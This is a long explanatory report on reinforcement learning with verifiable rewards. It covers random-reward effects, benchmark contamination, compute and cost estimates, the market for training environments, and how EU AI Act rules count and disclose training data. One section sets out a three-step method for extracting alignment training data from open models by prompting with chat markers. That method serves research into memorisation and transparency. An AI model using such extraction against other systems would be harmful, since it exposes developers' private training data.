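With a clipping limit of 20%, a token that starts at 85% has an upper bound of 102%, which no probability can reach, and a lower bound of 68%. If its probability falls below 68%, clipping removes further downward pushes but leaves the upward ones, so the token tends to recover. A token that starts at 50% can reach both of its bounds, 40% and 60%, and their effects roughly cancel. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen the model's most likely choices, which helps if those choices are good.

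More recent results show the effect isn't limited to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a version of OLMo-2 trained on sequences of random tokens, with random rewards. When each sequence came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real test questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the results were very different. The paper reports the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

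These training inputs contained no problems, and the rewards carried no information about correctness, so the model must already have been able to solve many of the test questions. The experiment doesn't establish how much of the change came from better mathematics and how much from a better answer format.

### Test questions in the corpus

A model's training data may also have included the test questions. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of questions, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama.

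In one case, the researchers gave the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Although the prompt didn't include the number 2²⁴, the model completed the question, which asks how many values of n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7.

Results on newer tests make memorisation the most likely explanation. Given the same 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the questions from AIME 2024 but none from AIME 2025 or a collection released in May 2025. If the model were only guessing how typical questions continue, it would probably have completed some of the new ones too.

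Contamination could explain much of the gain from random rewards. If a model has memorised an answer, random rewards may help simply by strengthening its habit of stating that answer in the right format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also suggests that such training makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. Shao and colleagues' random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On the newer AIME 2025, every reward that didn't depend on correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and rewards for correct answers did clearly better.

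Wu and colleagues tested the explanation with arithmetic expressions that a program generated at random after Qwen's release. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards produced little or none, and reversed rewards quickly destroyed the model's ability. The correct rewards gave partial credit for numerically close answers because exact matches were too rare.

But contamination can't account for everything, since MATH-500 questions in the corpus don't explain why an instruction with random tokens improved OLMo-2. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also reports that its training problems do not appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, although the model could still have memorised test questions. Gupta and Joshi list clipping, contamination and the strength of the original model as competing explanations, and consider the question open because the studies used different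 prompts, settings and models.

Both memorised answers and useful habits come from the corpus, but only the habits can help with new questions. Gains on old benchmarks could come from either.

### Recovering the post-training data

Post-training data can leave a trace of its own. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, recovered some of it from finished models with a simple method:

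1. They gave the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. Developers usually introduce these markers in post-training, so the model associates them with that stage.
2. They let the model continue freely, which often made it write both a question and an answer.
3. They repeated this many times and compared the results with the published training set.

The comparison used a model that measures similarity of meaning because character matching missed at least 90% of the recoverable material. For example, OLMo 2 reproduced a multiple-choice question and its solution but changed some of the wrong options.

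Barbero and colleagues studied reinforcement learning using Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model whose training questions are public. Among 100,000 texts the model generated, they found some exact training questions, including one about dividing a polynomial by 2 + 3z. This surprised them because reinforcement learning rewards answers and doesn't directly train the model to reproduce questions.

The model started from Qwen2.5, so it could have memorised some questions in pre-training. But reinforcement learning made it more likely to generate many of them, in some cases raising the probability from about one in 100 billion to one in 100,000. So at least part of the memorisation happened at this stage, although Barbero and colleagues don't know how.

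They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 public tasks, had it generate new ones, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on a selection of 57,000 of the generated tasks. The copy performed about as well as the first model. This is weaker evidence of recovery than the exact matches, because Qwen models can improve with very little useful training data.

The method requires control over the markers, which companies normally don't give to users of closed models, and confirming a match requires a copy of the training set. The method recovers questions and answers, but the reasoning the model generates with them may not be a rollout from its training. A recovered question is evidence that the model was trained on similar material, but it doesn't measure how much that material contributed to the model's ability.

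### Results found in no corpus

In a small experiment, Wu and colleagues tested models on arithmetic problems that no corpus contained. After training with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better than the best of sixteen attempts by the original model. The comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because the model was otherwise the same. Wu and colleagues think the model learned to combine single steps of arithmetic, which it could already do well, into longer calculations. Llama 3.1 8B, trained the same way, did not beat the best of sixteen attempts by its original version.

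The AI proofs of 2026 are far more impressive but much less controlled. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that month, found with Claude. Lean verified the proof. Claude can't have copied the complete proof from its pre-training corpus, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before. A model's output can therefore go beyond the results in its corpus, even if many of the definitions and techniques came from there.

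The proof doesn't show how much of this was due to reinforcement learning. Pre-training, Alpöge's guidance, the computing power used for the search and Lean's checks may all have contributed. To isolate RLVR's share, researchers would have to test the pre-RLVR model on the same problem, with the same guidance, tools and number of attempts.

Automatic checking also makes pass@k matter more in practice. Someone who needs a single reliable answer benefits mainly from a higher pass@1. But when Lean can find the one valid proof among 10,000 attempts, a model that succeeds rarely on many problems may be more useful than one that succeeds often on fewer.

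## The size of the shift in tokens, computing and money

How much of a reasoning model's training data is new depends on whether it is measured in tokens, computing or money. As a share of the total, reinforcement learning adds a tiny amount of text from outside the model, a larger amount that the model writes itself, and a slightly larger amount of computing. Its tasks may cost almost nothing or more than all of pre-training.

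### One model measured in different units

Suppose a developer trains a model with 40 billion active parameters (the ones it uses for each token, which may be only a fraction of its total). Pre-training covers 15 trillion tokens. For RLVR, the developer has 100,000 tasks of 200 tokens each. The model goes through them 10 times, making 16 attempts at each task on every pass. Attempts average 10,000 tokens, so this produces 16 million rollouts totaling 160 billion tokens.

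Training on one token takes about 6 arithmetic operations per active parameter, and generating one takes about 2. Pre-training therefore takes about 6 × 40 billion × 15 trillion operations. Reinforcement learning both generates and trains on each rollout token, so it takes about 8 × 40 billion × 160 billion operations.

| Measure | Pre-training | Reinforcement learning | Second as a share of the first |
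|---|---|---|---|
| Text from outside the model | 15 trillion tokens | 20 million tokens of tasks | 0.0001% |
| Text the model learns from | 15 trillion tokens | 160 billion tokens of rollouts | 1.1% |
| Operations | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 5.1 × 10²² | 1.4% |

The shares depend heavily on how long the attempts are. If the tasks were long software projects that took 100,000 tokens per attempt, reinforcement learning would need 14% as many operations as pre-training, while the task text would still be 0.0001% of the corpus. Reinforcement learning also takes up more hardware time than its share of operations suggests, because a model writes a rollout one token at a time but can process a whole document at once in pre-training.

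The tasks may be the largest expense. Barber and Denain found that suppliers usually charge between $200 and $2,000 for a task, so 100,000 of them would cost $20 million to $200 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 180,000 GPU hours for each trillion tokens of pre-training and assumes a rental price of $2 an hour. At those rates, pre-training a model of about DeepSeek-V3's size on 15 trillion tokens would cost $5.4 million. But developers can also generate tasks very cheaply. SWE-smith's software-repair tasks, for example, cost less than three cents each, not counting labour.

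### What developers and analysts report

Few developers publish how they divide computing between the stages of training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had released reasoning models, but only DeepSeek had shared details of its methods or compute allocation. The available figures for Google's and Alibaba's models are estimates from *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), by Kourabi and Patel, analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis. An independent web page, *DeepSeek V4*, compares DeepSeek's more recent models.

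| Model | Later training, relative to pre-training | Basis and date |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2%, all post-training | DeepSeek's GPU hours, December 2024 |
| Llama 3 405B | About 1%, imitation of examples only | Estimate by Erben and colleagues, 2025 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.5%, reasoning training | DeepSeek's cost figure, September 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Probably under 5% at launch, all post-training | Estimate by Kourabi and Patel, January 2026 |
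| Alibaba's Qwen models | About 5%, all post-training | Estimate by Kourabi and Patel, January 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | More than 10%, all post-training | *DeepSeek V4*, on a model from December 2025 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Not specified | *DeepSeek V4*, 2026 |

The figure for R1 is the $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for its reasoning training divided by the $5.3 million that pre-training V3 cost at the same rental price. Erben and colleagues give a much higher figure, about 20% of R1's total compute, but they took it from an estimate Erdil published before DeepSeek disclosed the cost.

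DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 also casts doubt on the estimate, cited by Epoch AI, that R1's reasoning training produced trillions of tokens. At $2 an hour, that sum pays for 147,000 GPU hours. Pre-training V3 took 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens, and in reinforcement learning the model has to generate the text as well as learn from it. R1 therefore probably generated well under a trillion tokens during this training.

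xAI has claimed a larger share of training compute for reinforcement learning than any other developer. When it released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said the model's reinforcement learning was on the scale of pre-training. In April 2025, OpenAI said it had used about ten times as much training compute for o3's reinforcement learning as for o1's. Neither company published the actual amounts of compute.

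Post-training can be a small share of a model's total compute and yet most of what a developer spends on a new version. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, OpenAI paid for that pre-training once and improved its models for about 18 months through post-training alone.

Newer methods make the division harder to draw. DeepSeek pre-trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, then used imitation and GRPO to train specialist models in different subjects. It combined these into one model by "on-policy distillation", in which a student model generates its own answers and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for each token. The student's answers resemble rollouts, but the training signal comes from other models instead of a verifier, so a single figure for "reinforcement learning" could include or leave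 out this stage.

### Returns to more computing

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how much pre-training to give up for more reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studied this trade-off with small models. It fitted a formula that predicts a model's reward from its size, pre-training tokens and reinforcement learning compute, and used it to find the best split for each total budget.

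The best share of total compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. Results changed little near the best split, so the exact percentages matter less than the upward trend. The paper also describes each reinforcement-learning run with a curve that rises and then levels off, which means extra compute eventually brings little gain.

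*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) concludes instead, from a simplified mathematical model, that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls. In the model, a developer divides compute among pre-training, imitation of examples and reinforcement learning, and pre-training always gets the largest share.

For a fixed post-training budget, better pre-training makes it worthwhile to spend a larger share on reinforcement learning. More errors in the intermediate steps of the worked examples have the same effect, because they make imitating those examples less useful.

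Both results could be right if the experiments covered only the range in which the best share is still rising. Neither establishes the best split for a leading model, because the largest model in the experiments was about one-sixtieth the size of the 40-billion-parameter example, and the analytical model leaves out much of what happens in real training.

A total for reinforcement learning also doesn't show how the compute is divided. Wilhelm (2026) separates the compute for generating rollouts, updating the model and scoring the answers in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* In the worked example, generation takes a quarter of the operations and updates take three quarters. If the program discarded half the rollouts before updating the model, as DAPO may do with uninformative groups, generation would take 40%. A judge as large as the model would add about as many operations as generation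 if it read every rollout.

With the same total compute, a larger model can make fewer attempts or fewer updates, because each token takes more compute. Wilhelm recommends that papers report how they divided the compute as well as the total. Two runs with the same total may have used very different amounts of training text, which readers can't see without that breakdown.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* calls the data on scaling reinforcement learning "thin" and suggests that developers have probably made the training much more efficient since o1 and o3. Estimates based on those early models may therefore understate what the same amount of computing can achieve now.

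### The market for environments

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments over the following year. This is the clearest published figure for environments alone, but it was only a possible budget, and no later report confirms what the company spent. Barber and Denain, who cite the figure, compare it with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

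Anthropic's computing costs have since grown quickly. The company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That total covers more than training, but even $1 billion a year for environments would be small beside it.

Prices vary with the quality of the simulation. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, while one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies, which would cost several million dollars at $20,000 each. A developer can reuse the copies for later models.

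Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies founded to sell environments, most of them with fewer than 20 employees. Palazzolo reports in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that investors valued one, Fleet, at $750 million. Larger data companies are also entering the market through acquisitions. Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* that Mercor acquired the environment builder Deeptune in July 2026.

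Most of the larger sums reported in the press cover other kinds of data work as well as environments. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91% of it from developers of AI models, according to a report by The Information relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to the experts it hires. Because these experts also rate answers and evaluate models, Mercor's revenue can't serve as an estimate of spending on environments.

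ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments combined in 2025, and $8 billion by 2030. *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, by 许, reports that SemiAnalysis analysts put AI laboratories' total data budgets for 2026 at more than $10 billion, and that some software tasks sell for more than $10,000 each.

Chinese developers buy from the same suppliers. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, Forbes estimated that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. Forbes gave no separate figure for environments. The article also describes a test in which Mercor trained a Qwen model on 1,928 tasks prepared by specialists, which raised the model's success rate on 480 separate tasks from 16.11% to 27.29%. If these results are typical, a few thousand tasks can greatly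 improve a model's performance on a narrow kind of work.

Suppliers argue that good tasks are worth their price because bad ones waste computing. The start-up Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts at a task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens. At those rates, the computing for one task costs $480 per training run, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five runs.

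The argument makes sense, but the figure is probably too high for many tasks. Mechanize says its group size of 64 comes from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek made 16 attempts at each question in R1-Zero's training steps. With 16 attempts, the lifetime cost falls to $600. Attempts in the worked example are much shorter, and all 160 at one task would cost $24 at the same token price. Mechanize sells tasks, so it has an interest in a high estimate.

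### How the EU counts training computation

The European Union's AI Act makes how computing is measured a legal question. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use two thresholds, both measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic operations counted above.

Under the European Commission's guidelines on the EU AI Act, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its developer must, among other duties, publish a summary of the training content. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes the model poses systemic risk, and its developer must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the Act on them.

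The two thresholds use different definitions of training compute. For the lower one, the developer counts operations that directly contribute to changing the model's parameters. For the higher one, the developer counts nearly everything that contributed to the model's abilities.

| Use of computing | Counts towards 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, including on model-written text | Yes |
| Updating the model on its rollouts | Yes |
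| Generating synthetic data that stays private, including samples the developer rejects | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training a reward model | No |
| Evaluating the finished model | No |
| Experiments that fail and whose results the developer discards | No |

The guidelines don't mention rollouts by name. Since rollouts are private text that a model generates for training, the compute used to generate them should count towards the 10²⁵ threshold, like that for other private synthetic data. It is less clear whether it counts towards the 10²³ threshold, but this rarely matters, because pre-training alone often takes even a one-billion-parameter model past it.

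The worked example comes to about 3.65 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so it is a general-purpose model below the systemic-risk threshold. To reach 10²⁵ through reinforcement learning alone, the developer would need about 20 trillion tokens of rollouts, or 125 times as many. For a model closer to the threshold, a little post-training could decide the matter. DeepSeek's largest V4 model has 49 billion active parameters and trained on about 33 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training. Later training that used 3% or 4% as much would take it over the line. (The guidelines allow an error of 30% in such estimates, so a calculation this close can't settle the question.)

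Because of the exclusions, a model's computing count may not reflect its abilities. A student model can gain a great deal from a teacher's reasoning, but its developer doesn't have to count the computing used to train the teacher. A developer can also leave out the computing used to generate a synthetic dataset if it makes the dataset public. The Commission allows this because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

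A different rule covers companies that modify someone else's model. According to the European Commission, they take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A company that bought the model in the worked example after pre-training could train it with reinforcement learning on about 3.75 trillion tokens of rollouts before reaching that limit.

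One AI provider objected to counting any of the compute used to generate synthetic data. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register that doesn't name the company, argues that this compute has "no direct connection" with what ends up in the final mixture. It adds that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset and can't isolate the compute for the parts they do use.

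The final guidelines avoid part of this problem by counting every sample. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, it counts all 100, so it doesn't have to work out how much computing went into the 10 it kept. But it can leave out failed experiments in generating synthetic data. So it still has to decide whether unused text came from a successful selection or a separate failed experiment, and the guidelines give no test for mixed cases.

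Erben and colleagues suggest instead counting a computation if it updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training material that depends on the model's current state. Rollouts meet the second condition because they reflect what the model can do at that point in training, but rephrased web pages don't, since any developer could train any model on them. This test is easier to apply than the Commission's rule, but the researchers acknowledge that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

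Generating training data can take far more computing than learning from it, as it did for AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing one move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and learning from it took about 10¹¹, a ratio of roughly 540 to 1. In the worked example, generating a token takes only a third as much computing as learning from it, but longer searches for each answer would bring a language model closer to AlphaGo Zero's ratio.

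Erben and colleagues propose limiting paperwork by letting developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of a model's training compute, unless a regulator asks for it. Most reported post-training shares would fall below that limit, so regulators would often receive no separate figure for reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues, like the unnamed provider, also recommend raising the systemic-risk threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP.

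## What disclosure rules ask and what developers report

The European Union and California both require AI developers to describe their training data publicly. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model, normally the company that develops and markets it, must publish a summary of the content used for training. California's AB 2013 requires a shorter statement. Both rules work best for datasets that exist before training starts, such as web crawls and books, and work poorly for rollouts, which the model generates during training.

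### The EU template

Providers must fill in a form from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary must cover every stage of training, including post-training, and open models are not exempt. A company that modifies someone else's model describes only the data it used for the modification and refers readers to the original model's summary.

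The duty applies to models released since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that trains a released model on more data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

Providers first report on the form how much data of each kind they used. For text, the bands are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. LLaMA's 1.4 trillion tokens and phi-1.5's 27 billion would fall in the same band. In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard compares several filings and finds that the questions about sources reveal real differences between providers, while the size bands often group very different models together.

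Most of the form concerns those sources:

| Source | What the provider must report |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for "large" datasets, and a general description of the rest |
| Licensed datasets | Whether it has any, and whether they contain text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | The same, plus names if they are publicly known and otherwise a general description |
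| Crawled data | The crawlers' names, purpose and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| User data | Whether it trained on users' exchanges with the model or data from its other products, and which products |
| Synthetic data | The names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market, and information about any others |
| Other sources | A description in prose, for example of digitised books or data labelled by hired people |

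A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind that the provider used. If 5 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in the earlier example came from public datasets, the threshold would be 150 billion tokens. The 100,000 tasks in that example contain 20 million tokens, so the provider would not have to name their source, even if they all came from one public dataset.

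The rule on domains is also hard to apply. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that it was unclear whether providers should work out the top 10% of domains for each kind of content or for all content together, and how they should measure size. If size means bytes, a video site could outrank every newspaper. Small companies list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

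### Where reinforcement learning fits

The form has no entry for RLVR. The placements below are an analysis of its wording, not official guidance.

| Material | Most likely place in the form | What the provider would have to report |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks from a published collection | Public datasets | A general description, unless the collection is "large" |
| Tasks extracted from pages the provider crawled | Crawled data | The site's domain, if it is in the top 10% |
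| Tasks that a model wrote for the provider | Synthetic data | The model's name, if it is on the market |
| An environment bought ready-made | Other private datasets | A general description, and the name only if it is publicly known |
| An environment that hired experts wrote | Other sources | A description in prose |
| A verifier that is an ordinary program | None | Nothing |
| A model judge's score | Synthetic data | The judge's name, if it is on the market |
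| A rollout | Unclear | Possibly nothing |

The form covers training content, so it has no place for the verifier, whose code the model never reads. A judge's score fits more easily because the Commission gives "AI feedback through reinforcement learning" as an example of synthetic data. The provider would name the judge but might not have to describe the data that shaped how it scores. For a model that is not on the market, the Commission requires a general description of the training data only if it is known, and only as far as needed to let people exercise their rights or to stop providers from getting around the rest of the form.

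The calendar environment described earlier combines public code, a rewritten bug report and model-written tests. The Commission tells providers to report a dataset only in the most relevant category, so if a supplier sells the environment ready-made, the provider could report it as a private dataset and not mention the public repository anywhere. The Commission makes an exception for synthetic data, so under a strict reading the provider would also have to report the model-written tests as synthetic data.

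Model-written pre-training text may also be reported outside the synthetic category. Providers report a public synthetic dataset as a public dataset. Motif 3, for example, took most of its training tokens from NVIDIA's public datasets, some of which Qwen models wrote. Its developer could meet the requirement for the large datasets by giving their names and links, and readers would have to follow the links to find out whether a model wrote the text. Chatbot answers that a crawler collects count as crawled data, because nobody generated them for the provider.

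Rephrased web pages, which could amount to trillions of tokens, are also hard to classify. They are better read as synthetic data, because the new model trains directly on sentences another model wrote, which fits the Commission's definition. But the Commission excludes the use of AI "to clean or enrich data", such as captioning images, from the synthetic category, and a provider could argue that a model which rewrites a messy page is cleaning it.

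The synthetic category is most useful for disclosing distillation. A company that trained on Claude's answers would have to name Claude, whether or not Anthropic had allowed it to use them. The Commission says this information may help companies understand how others have used their models.

### Wording that can leave rollouts out

The form measures training data after processing and "before the training of the model". Rollouts do not exist at that point, so a literal reading excludes them from the total. In the worked example, this would leave out 160 billion tokens. But 15 trillion and 15.16 trillion tokens both fall in the top band, so leaving them out would not change the answer on the form. It would change the answer only for a corpus just below 10 trillion tokens.

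The Commission also lets providers leave "dynamic datasets" out of the size estimate but does not define the term. Rollouts seem to qualify, since the program keeps generating new ones and discarding old ones. A growing store of user conversations seems to qualify too. The exception applies only to the size estimate, so providers still have to describe both as sources if they belong in the form.

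Whether rollouts belong there depends mostly on the definition of synthetic data as "the outputs of another AI model". In ordinary RLVR, a model trains on rollouts it generated itself. A provider could therefore answer that it used no synthetic data, even if its model had trained on billions of tokens of its own output.

But in the third stage of R1's training, DeepSeek retrained the base model on solutions from an intermediate version. Because one model generated the solutions and another was trained on them, DeepSeek would have to report them under the same definition. Two companies could therefore give opposite answers about very similar rollouts because one trained on them immediately and the other saved them for a later model.

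There is a good argument that providers should report rollouts anyway, because the Commission wants the summary to cover all sources and all stages of training, and "other sources" covers data that fits no other category. But the Commission's only example of reinforcement learning data in that category is human-generated. Including rollouts fits the purpose of the summary better, though a provider could satisfy this reading with one sentence saying that the model was trained on checkable tasks.

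Copyright holders would lose little if rollouts went unreported, because a rollout has no outside author. They have more reason to care about the tasks, which may come from textbooks or forums. The Commission also wants the summaries to help researchers judge a model's limitations, and omitting rollouts matters more for that purpose. Someone studying a model that is good at tax forms but poor at contracts would want to know which of the two it was trained on.

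### Three developers' accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic have both completed the form for recent models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 23 July. DeepSeek's model card for DeepSeek-V4 (2026), published in April, describes the training data in a few paragraphs and does not follow the form.

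| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | DeepSeek-V4 (model card) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens | Not stated |
| Public datasets named | Common Crawl | Common Crawl | None |
| Crawler | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | Not named |
| Dates of crawled data | March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 | Not stated |
| Domains crawled | Kinds of site only | Kinds of site only | Not stated |
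| Licensed data | "Other" | Yes | Yes |
| Users' exchanges with the model | No | Yes | A small part of the post-training examples may draw on user input |
| Data from other products | Yes, such as ChatGPT and Codex | Yes | Not stated |
| Models that wrote synthetic data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus unnamed models | Types of model only | Not mentioned |
| Reinforcement learning data | Not mentioned by name | Prompts and preference data | Not mentioned by name |
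| Other sources | Data made by OpenAI, vendors and professionals | Acquired physical texts | Not stated |

Both companies name Common Crawl without saying which snapshots they used. Each snapshot covers a particular period, so a publisher can't tell from these filings whether its pages were in the data. By contrast, NVIDIA and the developers of K2-V2 have said how many snapshots they used.

The dates for GPTBot are puzzling because OpenAI did not exist until 2015, so its crawler can't have collected pages in 2013. That date may refer to the age of the pages, or to material that someone else crawled. OpenAI also gives 6 August 2026 as the latest date for its training data, more than two months after the crawling ended. The later material must have come from other sources, which could include post-training data.

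The Commission's form offers only "yes" and "no" as answers on licences. Anthropic answered "yes". OpenAI added a third box, "other", and ticked it, explaining that its partnerships may include the right to display a partner's content as well as access to archives that are not public.

The two companies' answers on user data probably differ less than they appear to. OpenAI says it did not train GPT-6 Astra on interactions with "the AI model", but may have used interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex. The most likely explanation is that nobody outside the company could have talked to GPT-6 Astra before its release, so OpenAI counted conversations with earlier models under its other products. Those conversations contain the same kind of prompts and answers.

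Anthropic answered "yes" to both questions. It may use chats and coding sessions from users who allow it, and exchanges that users send feedback on. It may also use data from employees' work with internal versions of its models, so an employee could have contributed to a model's training before any customer had access to that model.

DeepSeek says its research team produces the question-and-answer pairs for post-training by hand or automatically, and that a small portion may be based on user input with identifying details removed. The card does not mention the GRPO training or on-policy distillation that DeepSeek used for V4, although both involve far more than a fixed set of questions and answers.

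Earlier DeepSeek disclosures also had gaps. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* notes that DeepSeek's account of its V3 model did not distinguish pages the company had crawled from existing public datasets, for example with e-books. The EU form has separate entries for crawled pages and public datasets.

OpenAI gives the most specific answer of the three on synthetic data, naming three of the models that generated it. It also used internal and third-party models, which it does not name, to generate examples for reasoning, coding, safety and other areas. The form required the names of any third-party models that were on the market. Anthropic mentions only "speech to text models, large language models (LLM), and vision-language models (VLM)", and adds that some of the data came from its own unreleased models.

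Even when a developer names the model that generated its synthetic data, readers can't fully trace where the data came from. GPT-5.6 comes in at least three versions (Luna, Terra and Sol), and OpenAI doesn't say which it used. Readers could check GPT-5.6's own summary to see what it learned from, but the researchers who collect these filings have found one only for Luna.

Only Anthropic acknowledges reinforcement learning data by name. It mentions "prompts", which could include RLVR tasks, only in its overview of text and images, so readers can't tell whether it wrote the prompts, bought them, or took them from public collections or users. OpenAI says it worked with experienced professionals on data about "real-world knowledge work", which could mean example answers, graded tasks or complete environments.

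Neither company says how many tasks it used, who built its environments or which models judged the answers, and neither mentions rollouts. The wording of the form may allow these omissions, but a reader could not learn from either filing that a model writes much of the text it trains on during reinforcement learning.

### How researchers grade the summaries

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort and Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin and Gahntz of Mozilla developed a way to score the filings. They divided the form into 242 checks, such as whether the provider names its crawlers and whether its links work.

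The AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* gives each check a weight from 1 to 25, based on how important the researchers considered the information. If a section had only two checks, with weights of 25 and 1, a provider that met only the second would score 1/26, or about 4%. The transparency score combines checks for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness score combines accessibility, which includes working links, with how well the intended readers can understand the information. An A+ requires at least 95%, a C+ 60%, a C 50% and a D+ 40%.

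The researchers initially treat most statements as correct unless the summary contradicts itself. A high score for correctness therefore doesn't mean anyone has compared the summary with the company's records.

The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) scores Anthropic's filing at 56% for transparency (a C) and 49% for usefulness (a D+).

| Part of the filing | Transparency | Usefulness |
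|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 36% | 44% |
| Private datasets | 35% | 100% |
| Crawled data | 65% | 24% |
| User data | 45% | 50% |
| Synthetic and other data | 51% | 41% |
| Data processing | 90% | 57% |

The lab criticised Anthropic for not listing the models that wrote its synthetic data or the services that supplied its user data. Anthropic gave a good description of the crawler but a poor one of what it collected. The score of 100% for private datasets is odd, since Anthropic says only that they cover "diverse domains and content types". The accessibility checks did not apply to that part, so the score depends only on whether readers can understand the little that Anthropic wrote. The scores for single parts are therefore less reliable than the overall grades.

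Few companies published summaries at first. In December 2025, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of their training data, in model cards. In March 2026, Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published summaries. The number of summaries rose sharply around August, when the EU could begin to enforce the rule.

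| Date | Summaries found | Models apparently missing one |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | 5 | Not counted |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

The August figures come from the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and the December figures come from its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*. The share of listed models with a summary barely changed between August and December because the lab was also adding models to its list. The count of missing summaries is preliminary. Some models may not need their own summary if another one covers them, but the list also omits Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi models, so the true number could be higher.

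The lab had graded 64 summaries by December. For transparency, 46 received a C+ or C, 15 did better and three did worse. For usefulness, 27 received a D+ or lower. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5 got a C and a D+, and DeepSeek-V4 got a D+ for both.

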